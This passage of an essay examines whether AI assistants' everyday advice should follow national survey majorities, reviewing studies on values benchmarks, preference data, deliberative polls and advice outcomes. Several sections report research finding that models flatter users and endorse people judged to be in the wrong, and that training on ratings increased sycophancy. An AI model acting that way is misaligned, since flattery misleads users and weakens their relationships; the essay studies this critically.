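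For most models, country explained much less when the researchers used only the 21 portraits of people with different values instead of the full set of questions. The full set also covered gay rights, gender equality, climate change and the European Union, where national politics and media may have more influence. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country still explained much more than social background on the portraits.

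### How country can explain 6% or 28%

Bautista and colleagues found that country explains up to 28% of the variation in people's answers to single questions, while Wightman and colleagues found that it explains 5 to 7% of the variation in how close people's answers were to a model's over a long list of questions. These results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of variation.

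Combining questions can raise the share that country explains, because individual quirks partly cancel out while national differences often point the same way. Suppose country explains a share ρ of the variation in alignment on each of k questions. Let s be the correlation between questions in the national differences, and r the correlation in the differences between individuals within a country. For the average over all the questions, country explains

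ρ(1 + (k − 1)s) / [ρ(1 + (k − 1)s) + (1 − ρ)(1 + (k − 1)r)]

With 40 questions, ρ = 6%, s = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the result is 21%. The correlations are invented, but the example shows that a country effect can be small on every question and still substantial over the whole set.

Two people can also be equally aligned with a model but disagree with each other. If the model answers 3 on a five-point scale, answers of 1 and 5 are equally aligned with it, though they are as far apart as the scale allows. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how much of the variation in Europeans' values comes from their country.

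Wightman and colleagues conclude that their results support both sides of the dispute over national culture, and that researchers should consider both country and social background. That seems right for tests of stated values. The models gave no advice in this study, so it is still unknown whether the same groups would find a model's advice closest to their own views.

### Varied people and uniform models

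A Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), came closer to advice by asking people which chatbot replies they preferred. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", in a local language, except that half the participants in India saw them in English.

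For each prompt, participants chose among four short replies. Three came from a set the researchers had selected to express different values, one at each end of a dimension and one in between. The fourth was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts used one of two dimensions originally derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

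In every country, people's preferences varied widely along both dimensions. The distributions were also very similar across countries, although the same two dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distributions were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political, while the survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. This is another reason to doubt that a general values survey can serve as ground truth for everyday advice.

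The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values the replies expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart. Only 41% of people's scores were in the region the models covered. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of its generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

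The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the Llama reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two replies of that kind to choose from. This concern is reasonable, but the exclusion also removes much of the evidence that people liked a model's ordinary replies. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

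The exclusion also left few choices per person. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each would rest on about three choices. If people picked at random among the three selected replies, about three-quarters of them would appear to lean one way or the other after three choices. Some of the spread within countries is therefore probably noise, and random choices would also make the countries look alike. The models' scores were averages over many more prompts, which makes the models look more uniform by comparison, but chance can't explain why nearly all of them leaned the same way.

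### What uniform replies do to preference data

Developers often train models on preference data, in which people choose the best of several replies to the same prompt. Language models usually write the replies. If all the replies advise the eldest child to take the job, a person who thinks the eldest child should stay can't express that view, and it will look from the data as if nobody holds it.

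Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four replies to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. When they asked the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call the second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

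They then tested whether a model could learn particular preferences from each kind of data, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. A GPT-4o judge played a person who always prefers one value, and chose among the replies as that person would. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models' replies with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

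| Value the judge preferred | Independent replies from one model | Independent replies from 21 models | Varied replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Asking one model for varied replies worked far better than collecting independent replies from 21 models, though not in every case. When the researchers gave the smaller Llama model ten examples of replies with survival values instead of training it, the varied replies produced a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for the replies from 21 models. Real people's choices would also be harder to learn from than the consistent preferences of the judge used in the experiment.

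The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. These people were paid annotators, separate from the YouGov samples. As a group they were highly educated, 69% of those in India were men, and all needed some English. The dataset includes smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education, so it shouldn't serve as a national survey. Its main advantage for studying disagreement is that at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Researchers can therefore see which prompts divide people and sometimes why.

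A survey benchmark can have the same problem, because respondents can disagree only among the options they see. If all three options are versions of "take the job", the results will show a consensus for leaving, no matter how many respondents think staying is better.

### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark should publish the share of respondents who chose each option on every item, including "don't know". Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke similarly argue that averages are a poor way to capture how compatible people's values are within a culture. Other researchers can also use the full distribution to recalculate the scores with a different measure.

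Testers should also break down the results by groups likely to disagree, such as rural and urban adults, income groups and religions, and report each group's sample size, since small groups have wide margins of error. If a prompt says the user lives in a city, the tester can compare the advice with urban adults' answers as well as national ones. Subgroup results can't replace the full distribution, because much disagreement doesn't follow the categories that surveys record.

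Each item also needs a measure of consensus. A simple one is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer:

C = Σ pᵢ²

Its minimum depends on the number of options, k, so items with different numbers of options need a rescaled version that runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity:

C′ = (C − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

| Respondents' answers | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
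| 55%, 30%, 15% (the eldest child) | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.35 | 0.02 |

By this measure, opinion on the eldest child is much closer to an even split than to unanimity, even though one answer has a majority. A tester could report models' scores separately for items with high and low consensus, because disagreeing with 90% of a country is stronger evidence that a model doesn't reflect the views of the country's people than disagreeing with 55%. For items on an ordered scale, the tester should add a measure of spread, since C treats one person's "agree" and another's "strongly agree" as complete disagreement.

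Some items have no clear majority. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know. Excluding these respondents can create a majority that doesn't exist. If 33% of a country favour something, 24% oppose it and 43% are undecided, excluding the undecided would put support at 58%.

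Benchmarks should score these items separately. KorNAT's neutral rule was meant to do this, but its sharp cutoff made some answer keys unreliable. A safer rule would use majority match only when the majority is larger than the margin of error and the same answer leads in each large subgroup. The eldest child's dilemma meets the first condition but not the second, because urban adults slightly prefer going and sending money. For an item like this, the benchmark could report how far the model is from each group and how often its replies mention that people disagree.

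## Do quick survey answers match what people want on reflection?

The 55% who say the eldest child should stay may have thought about the case for only ten seconds. A survey benchmark uses such answers as ground truth for what people want from advice, but researchers could collect at least three other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How researchers would collect it for the eldest child's dilemma |
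|---|---|
| Quick stated answer | Ask what an assistant should recommend and record the reply |
| Choice between responses | Show people several pieces of written advice and record which one they prefer |
| Considered judgment | Give people facts and arguments, let them discuss the case, then ask |
| Satisfaction afterwards | Ask people who followed the advice, perhaps a year later, whether they are glad they did |

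A quick survey answer is a stated preference. When people choose between responses, researchers infer a revealed preference from their choices. A reflective preference is what a person would want after learning the relevant facts, hearing other views and thinking it over, and a considered judgment is the closest anyone can get to it.

A person's answer about what advice they want can depend on how and when they are asked. In a survey, an eldest child deciding whether to move away for a job might say that an assistant should be blunt. If shown two replies, they might prefer the one that says taking the job isn't selfish. After a long talk with their siblings, they might decide that staying matters more than they had thought. A year later, they might wish the assistant had asked about their parents' savings. A developer trying to give this person the advice they want would write a different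 reply depending on which of these answers they used.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers and economists have argued that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were better informed. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant information, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or sadism, when adding up what is good for society.

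Peter Railton's 1986 version fits advice best. He asked what a person, if fully informed, would want their actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed eldest child would already know whether their parents can cope alone and have no reason to ask the parents' doctor, but would want their actual self to ask.

On any of these views, a quick answer can be wrong by the respondent's own standards. Suppose someone says "stay" only because they assume the parents couldn't afford a carer. If they learn that the parents could, they may change their answer without changing their values.

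A standard objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as informed. Figures on loneliness among old people are a reason to stay, while figures on lifetime earnings are a reason to go, and both may be accurate. Nobody can absorb every relevant fact, so whoever picks the facts can influence the result. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid makes picking them harder, since a recording of a tearful mother is more vivid than a table of wages.

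Another objection is that reflection may have no single end point. The same person might settle on one answer after talking the dilemma over with a priest and a different one after talking to an economist. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem for theories that require full information. They argued that someone who vividly knows all the alternatives can't appreciate some lives from the inside, and that a person changed by so much knowledge may no longer be a good judge of what suits the person they were before.

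These objections are serious for a definition of what is good for someone, but they matter less for a survey. A survey only has to show whether people's answers change when they learn somewhat more, and whether different ways of informing them lead to the same answers.

### What people ask for and what they reward

PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, can be used to compare people's stated preferences with their choices. Researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific and collected the data in late 2023. The sample included groups of about 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but as a whole it leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

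Participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them and described in their own words how an AI should behave. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any topic, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Each conversation began with up to four of 21 language models answering the participant's opening message. The participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", scored out of 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, participants said how much each quality had mattered in choosing their preferred first answer.

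*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants in October 2026. The averages below are out of 100.

| Quality | Importance stated in advance | Importance in choosing a response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
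| Covers multiple viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 |

When asked in advance, participants rated reflecting their values or culture as the least important quality, but it was the only one they rated as more important when explaining an actual choice. About 61% of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where this quality would matter more. Participants could also mark a quality as not applicable, which removed those cases from the average. Even so, a general question about AI may understate how much people care about their values in a conversation that involves them.

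Chen and colleagues then compared answers to the same message to see which features went with higher ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings went with scores 1.9 points higher, and language about refusing or being an AI went with scores 2.1 points lower. The survey hadn't asked about any of these features. Cautious wording made almost no difference, even though participants had rated safety at 80.5.

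The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so participants who preferred longer answers may have been rewarding those that said enough to be useful. This preference doesn't show that people want very long answers.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who called a quality important rewarded it more than others did. They found no clear evidence of this when they measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. The average extra reward was about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When they used other participants' impressions of each model instead, people who cared relatively more about factual answers gave higher ratings to models that others considered factual, and the average extra reward across the seven qualities was about 0.9 points.

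Participants' stated priorities corresponded to qualities that people perceive in a model, but not to the text features that the researchers had expected to produce those perceptions. Some of the text measures were poor. The density of numbers and names had almost no relationship with how factual an answer seemed, though longer answers did seem more factual. An eldest child who asks for honest advice may sincerely want it and still give the highest rating to a long reply that only sounds honest.

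Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less weight to length in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. In a survey about advice, it may therefore be more useful to ask whether an assistant should mention the siblings before recommending anything than to ask how important "helpfulness" is.

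Even people's own conversation histories helped little in predicting their choices. Adding personal information improved the prediction of which of two answers someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved it by 1.11 points. Participants differed consistently in some tastes, especially for answer length, but a typical history of six conversations was too short to measure those tastes well.

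### Preferences "top of mind"

The free-text descriptions in PRISM have the opposite weakness, because people could ask for anything but had little time to think. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 of them in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Participants were asked to write two to five sentences on the traits an AI should always show and the behaviour it should avoid. Answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the entire survey, about 20 questions, in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the answers "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by recent news and people's familiarity with AI.

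Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. They disagreed openly about how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that is lost when people only choose between two responses.

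A short answer that leaves something out isn't evidence that the person doesn't want it. Few people would think to write that an assistant should ask about their siblings, but many might agree if a researcher suggested it. The coding adds uncertainty too, since two human coders agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49) on which values the answers expressed.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The researchers had used the original ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everybody's ratings, and the other also learned a profile of each participant. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They also talked to the untrained original and to a version whose prompt included a written description of the participant. The conversations covered the three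 kinds of topic from the first study, plus emotional wellbeing.

Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the individual profiles added surprisingly little. The result shows that what people generally liked in 2023 still appealed to them two years later, but it is much weaker evidence that each person's own tastes had lasted. Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more likely to seek a relationship with the user and more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with or flattered users too much. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests, although the long-term effects may be harmful.

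### Why immediate approval is a poor standard

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined that danger in personal advice. The study first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An LLM judge coded the replies, and the endorsement rate excludes those that neither explicitly approved nor explicitly disapproved.

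| Material | Human endorsement | Models' endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | No comparison | 47% |

It is unclear from the paper whether "48% higher" means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at 87%, or 48% more than the human rate, which would put them at about 58%. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so it doesn't mean that people never side with someone who describes a conflict.

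Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be flattering or critical.

The flattering replies made people more confident that they were right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The effects were smallest in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model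 more and were more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism, so their results can't show how either would compare with a neutral reply. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They didn't ask participants months later whether they regretted not apologising, and some people in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for.

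Immediate approval looks like a poor standard even without that evidence. Suppose the eldest child asks a flattering assistant about taking the job, and a younger sister asks it whether she is right to be angry about being left with the parents. The assistant sides with each of them. Both may rate the advice highly, even though their positions conflict, because the ratings mostly reflect what each hoped to hear.

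Cheng and colleagues used a crowd's judgment as their standard for assessing flattery. They acknowledge that Reddit users' verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, though the results held when they used online crowdworkers instead. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they added that they were measuring how common sycophancy is, not defining how an ideal model should behave. The experiments therefore show that advice seekers' approval can conflict with the crowd's judgment, but they can't establish that the crowd is right.

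Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which would make models look too agreeable by comparison. Their donation experiment, described in the first section, used ordinary people as the human advisers. In it, 87% of AI advisers explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of human advisers. The gap between people and models therefore doesn't depend on Reddit, although the human advisers also agreed quite often.

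This evidence is partly encouraging for a survey benchmark. Survey respondents are more like the crowd than the user, because they judge someone else's problem and gain nothing from a flattering answer. But they also know very little about the case.

A survey benchmark can still fail to detect flattery. If 55% of 1,000 users already want to stay, 30% want to go and send money, and 15% want to leave it to the siblings, an assistant that tells every user to do what they already want would match the invented survey exactly, with a total variation distance of zero. A tester could catch this by writing three versions of the eldest child's message with the same facts, each leaning towards a different option. If the recommendation changes every time, the model is following the user's wishes rather than the facts.

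### What deliberative polls add

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of people, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several about AI in partnership with technology companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about chatbots that Meta organised with the lab in October 2023.

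YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. Another 1,108 people formed a control group that answered both surveys without discussion. Participants first received briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked. Over a weekend, they discussed the pros and cons of 38 proposals in small video groups, where software managed the speaking order and encouraged quiet members to talk. They also put questions to panels of experts who disagreed with each other.

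Two of the proposals were about whether a chatbot should draw on perspectives from organisations in the user's country. One made an exception for perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups. The other applied regardless of the organisations' record on either issue.

| Country | Support with the exception, before and after | Support without it, before and after |
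|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53.4% → 61.3% | 53.5% → 43.7% |
| Germany | 57.5% → 70.4% | 28.3% → 30.0% |
| Spain | 59.5% → 68.1% | 34.5% → 34.4% |
| United States | 51.4% → 62.4% | 35.3% → 38.7% |

In Brazil, the two proposals were equally popular at first, but the one with the exception was almost 18 points ahead by the end. A quick survey there would have missed a distinction that mattered to people once they had discussed it. For the proposal with the exception, only the German and American changes were statistically significant, and for the other proposal, only the Brazilian change was.

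Discussion affected opinion differently across countries. Support for designing chatbots to seem human rose from 37.7% to 53.7% in Spain but fell from 41.9% to 39.6% in Germany. Many other views hardly changed. Chang and colleagues argue that these stable views matter as much as the changes, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

Some of the apparent changes come from people who had no opinion at the start. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a forum of 319 Americans about AI glasses, which it held with Meta in November 2025. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59.2% to 67.9%, while the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 10.7% to 1.7%. Among people with an opinion, support rose only from about 66% to 69%, and the average rating didn't change significantly.

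Other views in that forum did shift. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and support for having no rules in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. But the report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so it doesn't show how much of these changes came from the discussion.

Participants' knowledge of AI also improved unevenly. The share who could say what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 38.4% to 55.0%, but the share who knew what kind of data such models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. Many participants' considered judgments about AI were therefore still based on a poor understanding of how it works.

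The forum most relevant to survey benchmarks also took place in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred AI agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardised ones, but they wanted agents to ask users about their norms rather than infer them from location or language. PRISM-X participants similarly preferred methods that ask people what they want over methods that guess from their demographics or chat history. An assistant that gives every user in a country the majority's advice would make the kind of assumption these participants disliked.

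These results don't show whether the changes lasted, because the published comparisons cover only the surveys before and after each event. A forum's conclusions can also become outdated as public opinion changes. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who saw AI as having a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after discussion. In 2025, the share in a new American sample rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, which was still below the 2023 group's starting level.

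### Small samples, framing and cost

Deliberative polls have small samples, and discussion makes them effectively smaller. People in the same group hear the same arguments, so their final answers may resemble each other. If n people discuss in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group, the design effect is roughly

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose 319 people discuss the eldest child's dilemma in groups of ten, and r is 0.1. Then D is 1.9, and the margin of error on a result of 55% rises from 5.5 to 7.5 points, even before allowing for weighting.

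Participants are also unusually willing to take part. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed in 2023 ended up in the forum. Weighting can't correct for any greater interest in AI or enjoyment of debate.

The philosophers' question about who decides what counts as informed arises in practice through framing, because organisers choose the proposals, the arguments for and against them, and the experts. When a company helps organise a forum about its own products, it may leave out options it wouldn't want to adopt, even if every argument in the briefing is fair. Outside review reduces this risk, as does a moderator that treats everyone alike, though 20% of participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

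Time may be the greatest obstacle. The 2023 forum took a weekend to cover 38 proposals. At that rate, the 4,000 values questions in KorNAT, the South Korean benchmark, would take about 105 weekends.

A cheaper method is to give short briefings to randomly chosen parts of an ordinary survey sample. Some respondents would answer the eldest child's dilemma immediately. Others would first read a page on what home care costs and how families share it, and a third group would read the same facts in a different order, with different examples. Suppose the immediate answers split as before, with 55% for staying, 30% for going and sending money, and 15% for leaving it to the siblings, while both briefed groups split 42/46/12. For a model that always recommends staying, the distance from the survey answers would rise from 0.45 to 0.58. For one that always recommends going and sending money, it would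 fall from 0.70 to 0.54, making that model the closer of the two.

In that case, the quick answers would be poor ground truth for this dilemma. If the two briefed groups disagreed, that would be evidence that the result depends on the briefing, and the benchmark could report a range instead of one set of shares. If all three groups agreed, the quick answers would be a reasonable substitute for slower ones, at least for people given a page of facts.

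### What happens after people take the advice

People who follow advice learn things they couldn't learn from a survey or a discussion. But few studies have tracked people long enough to find out how well the advice worked, and several that appear relevant measure something else.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters didn't know which replies came from GPT-4o or GPT-5 and which were popular comments by Reddit users. They ranked both models' replies above the top human comment, and the gap was wider when they were asked about long-term benefit.

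The wording of the question also mattered when Kumar and colleagues used AI to improve existing replies. Improved human comments ranked first for overall effectiveness, but improved GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. Asking people which advice is best may therefore produce a different winner from asking which will help most in the long run. In both cases, the raters were predicting what would happen to the person who had asked for advice, and nobody checked those predictions.

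Maier and colleagues observed a decision with real money. Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advisers' advice, but the amounts they offered the charity didn't differ significantly. The averages were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Participants decided right after the chat, so the experiment measured the advice's influence, not whether people were later happy with their choice.

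*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a Google model about relationships once a day for five days. The model had access to earlier sessions for some participants, answers to a personal questionnaire for others, and no personal information for the rest. Repeated use was the main thing that changed how competent, useful and close to them people felt the model was, whether or not it was personalised. Talking to the AI could also change how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people. These are effects of using an adviser for five days, and most of the measures don't show whether following a particular recommendation turned out well.

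The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, people talked with an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. If the result in the title holds more widely, people's acting on advice is weak evidence that the advice is good for them.

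Satisfaction would also be hard to interpret. An eldest child who went abroad never finds out how staying would have felt, and people tend to accept decisions they can't reverse. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. The child may also be happy with the result while the parents and siblings are unhappy.

People who follow advice also differ from people who ignore it. In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 200 eldest children to receive one of two recommendations and ask them a year later whether they are satisfied.

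| Recommendation | Followed it | Satisfied among those who followed | Satisfied among those who didn't | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and send money | 60 of 100 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 65% |
| Stay | 70 of 100 | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 70% |

"Go and send money" looks better than "stay" among people who followed the advice, but worse among everyone who received it. Comparing everyone is fairer because people received a recommendation at random but chose whether to follow it. With only 100 people in each group, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

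Few ethics boards would let researchers randomly assign people advice about leaving their parents. They might allow it for smaller decisions, such as how to turn down a wedding invitation, where both pieces of advice are harmless and the results are known within weeks. Researchers could then check whether the advice survey respondents favoured was also the advice people were glad to have received.

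## Should an assistant give the advice that most people in a country expect?

Suppose researchers ask the right question, draw a good sample and give people time to think, and 55% still say the eldest child should stay. Whether an assistant should then give that advice is an ethical question.

1. Everyday advice carries values, so an assistant that gives it can't be neutral.
2. One developer's values should not spread to users all over the world.
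3. The views of the population that a user lives among are the fairest available alternative.
4. Therefore, everyday advice should follow those views.

The first two premises are largely true, but they support the conclusion less than they seem to. The claim that a population's views are the fairest alternative is much harder to defend.

### Can advice be neutral?

Advice to go and send money assumes that money can partly replace a child's presence. Advice to stay puts the parents' needs above the career. Even a list of options involves a judgment, because it presents leaving the parents to the siblings as respectable, though only 15% of respondents chose that. More capable models won't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often face questions with no morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone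 doesn't settle which tradeoffs to make.

Still, much of a good reply is factual. The eldest child may not know what a carer costs, whether the parents qualify for state help, or whether the employer would hold the job for six months. If a carer costs a tenth of the new salary, the dilemma may mostly disappear. An assistant can also ask what the eldest child wants before recommending anything. Values still influence which facts the assistant gives first, so developers can't make its advice neutral, but they can make it depend less on values than a bare recommendation would.

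### One developer's values in every country

A model whose advice reflects strong views on family duty can affect millions of people, while an aunt with the same views affects one family. Few people choose a model's values. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that employees of AI companies write most of the text of "AI constitutions", the documents that set out those values, with some outside consultation. When the prompt named no country, most of the models tested in the 90-society study gave answers closest to their own portrayal of the United States, so users elsewhere may already be getting advice that reflects a foreign outlook.

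Another reason to respect local practice is that a country's customs often depend on each other. Suppose the eldest child inherits the family home in return for looking after the parents, and few people have pensions. An eldest child who follows advice written for another country could lose the house and leave the parents without an income. The people who live with this arrangement know things about it that a developer abroad doesn't, and they will suffer the consequences if the advice is wrong.

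What the eldest child could lose by going is a reason for an assistant to know about inheritance and pensions, but not to share the majority's opinion about duty. An assistant could explain exactly what the child could lose and still recommend going.

The objection to one developer's influence also applies to following a national majority. Suppose 45% of adults in a country of 100 million people disagree with the majority's recommendation. An assistant that follows the majority would still give that recommendation to everyone. Advice would vary more across the world than if one developer chose it, but people in each country would still hear only one view.

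Some values may also be worth spreading. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should train every model to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, whatever the local population prefers. They would let models adapt to local language and conventions, and to legitimate disagreements about values that respect this "floor". One of their examples is bribery, which people in some places consider normal. If the eldest child asked how to bribe an official for a hospital bed, an assistant that followed local opinion might help, and another patient would lose the bed.

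The case against helping with the bribe is convincing. But the floor does little to resolve the original dilemma, because all three options are lawful and an honest adviser could recommend any of them.

### Is the majority's view the fairest alternative?

Unlike a company's internal discussions, a survey counts everyone equally, lets outsiders check the result, and can be repeated when opinions change. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses another reason to consult the public, which is that people may know what is good for them better than ethicists and their theories do. Experts may also have biases that disadvantage some groups. But the paper warns supporters of democratic methods to take the case for expert judgment seriously and not caricature it.

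People may typically be better off if they have a say in the rules an AI follows, but that wouldn't show that the majority is right about this eldest child. And if people know best what is good for them, the obvious person to ask is the eldest child, who knows the parents, rather than 1,000 strangers who have read three lines about them. The argument supports giving the public a say in how assistants behave more than it supports giving everyone the majority's advice.

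### What people believe and what is right

If support for staying fell from 55% to 45% over a winter, an assistant that followed the majority would reverse its advice, although nothing about the parents had changed. What people believe doesn't by itself make advice right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, but not as the final standard.

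The strength of this evidence depends on how people form their opinions. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority view of a large group can be far more reliable than its individual members' views. If 1,001 respondents each independently had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time, but if that chance were 45%, the majority would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Respondents in one country also don't judge independently, because many learned about family duty from the same schools, sermons and television dramas.

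Everyday advice can be better or worse even without a single correct answer. An adviser who finds out that a sister next door is glad to help will usually do better than one who doesn't ask, whichever option they recommend. A defender of matching could therefore not rely on the lack of an agreed correct answer to show that there is nothing better to go on than what people think.

### When the majority is unjust to the person asking

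One of the dilemmas in the ten-country audit came from a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women in her country say she should. With equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the population agrees with the husband, so an assistant that follows the majority tells her to stop working, even though most women disagree. The survey respondents would not bear the consequences if she took that advice, but she would lose her income and perhaps her means of leaving if the marriage went badly.

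*Justice After Identity* notes that an AI can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. A wife who disagrees with her husband, his family and most of the country is in much the same position, even though women aren't a minority.

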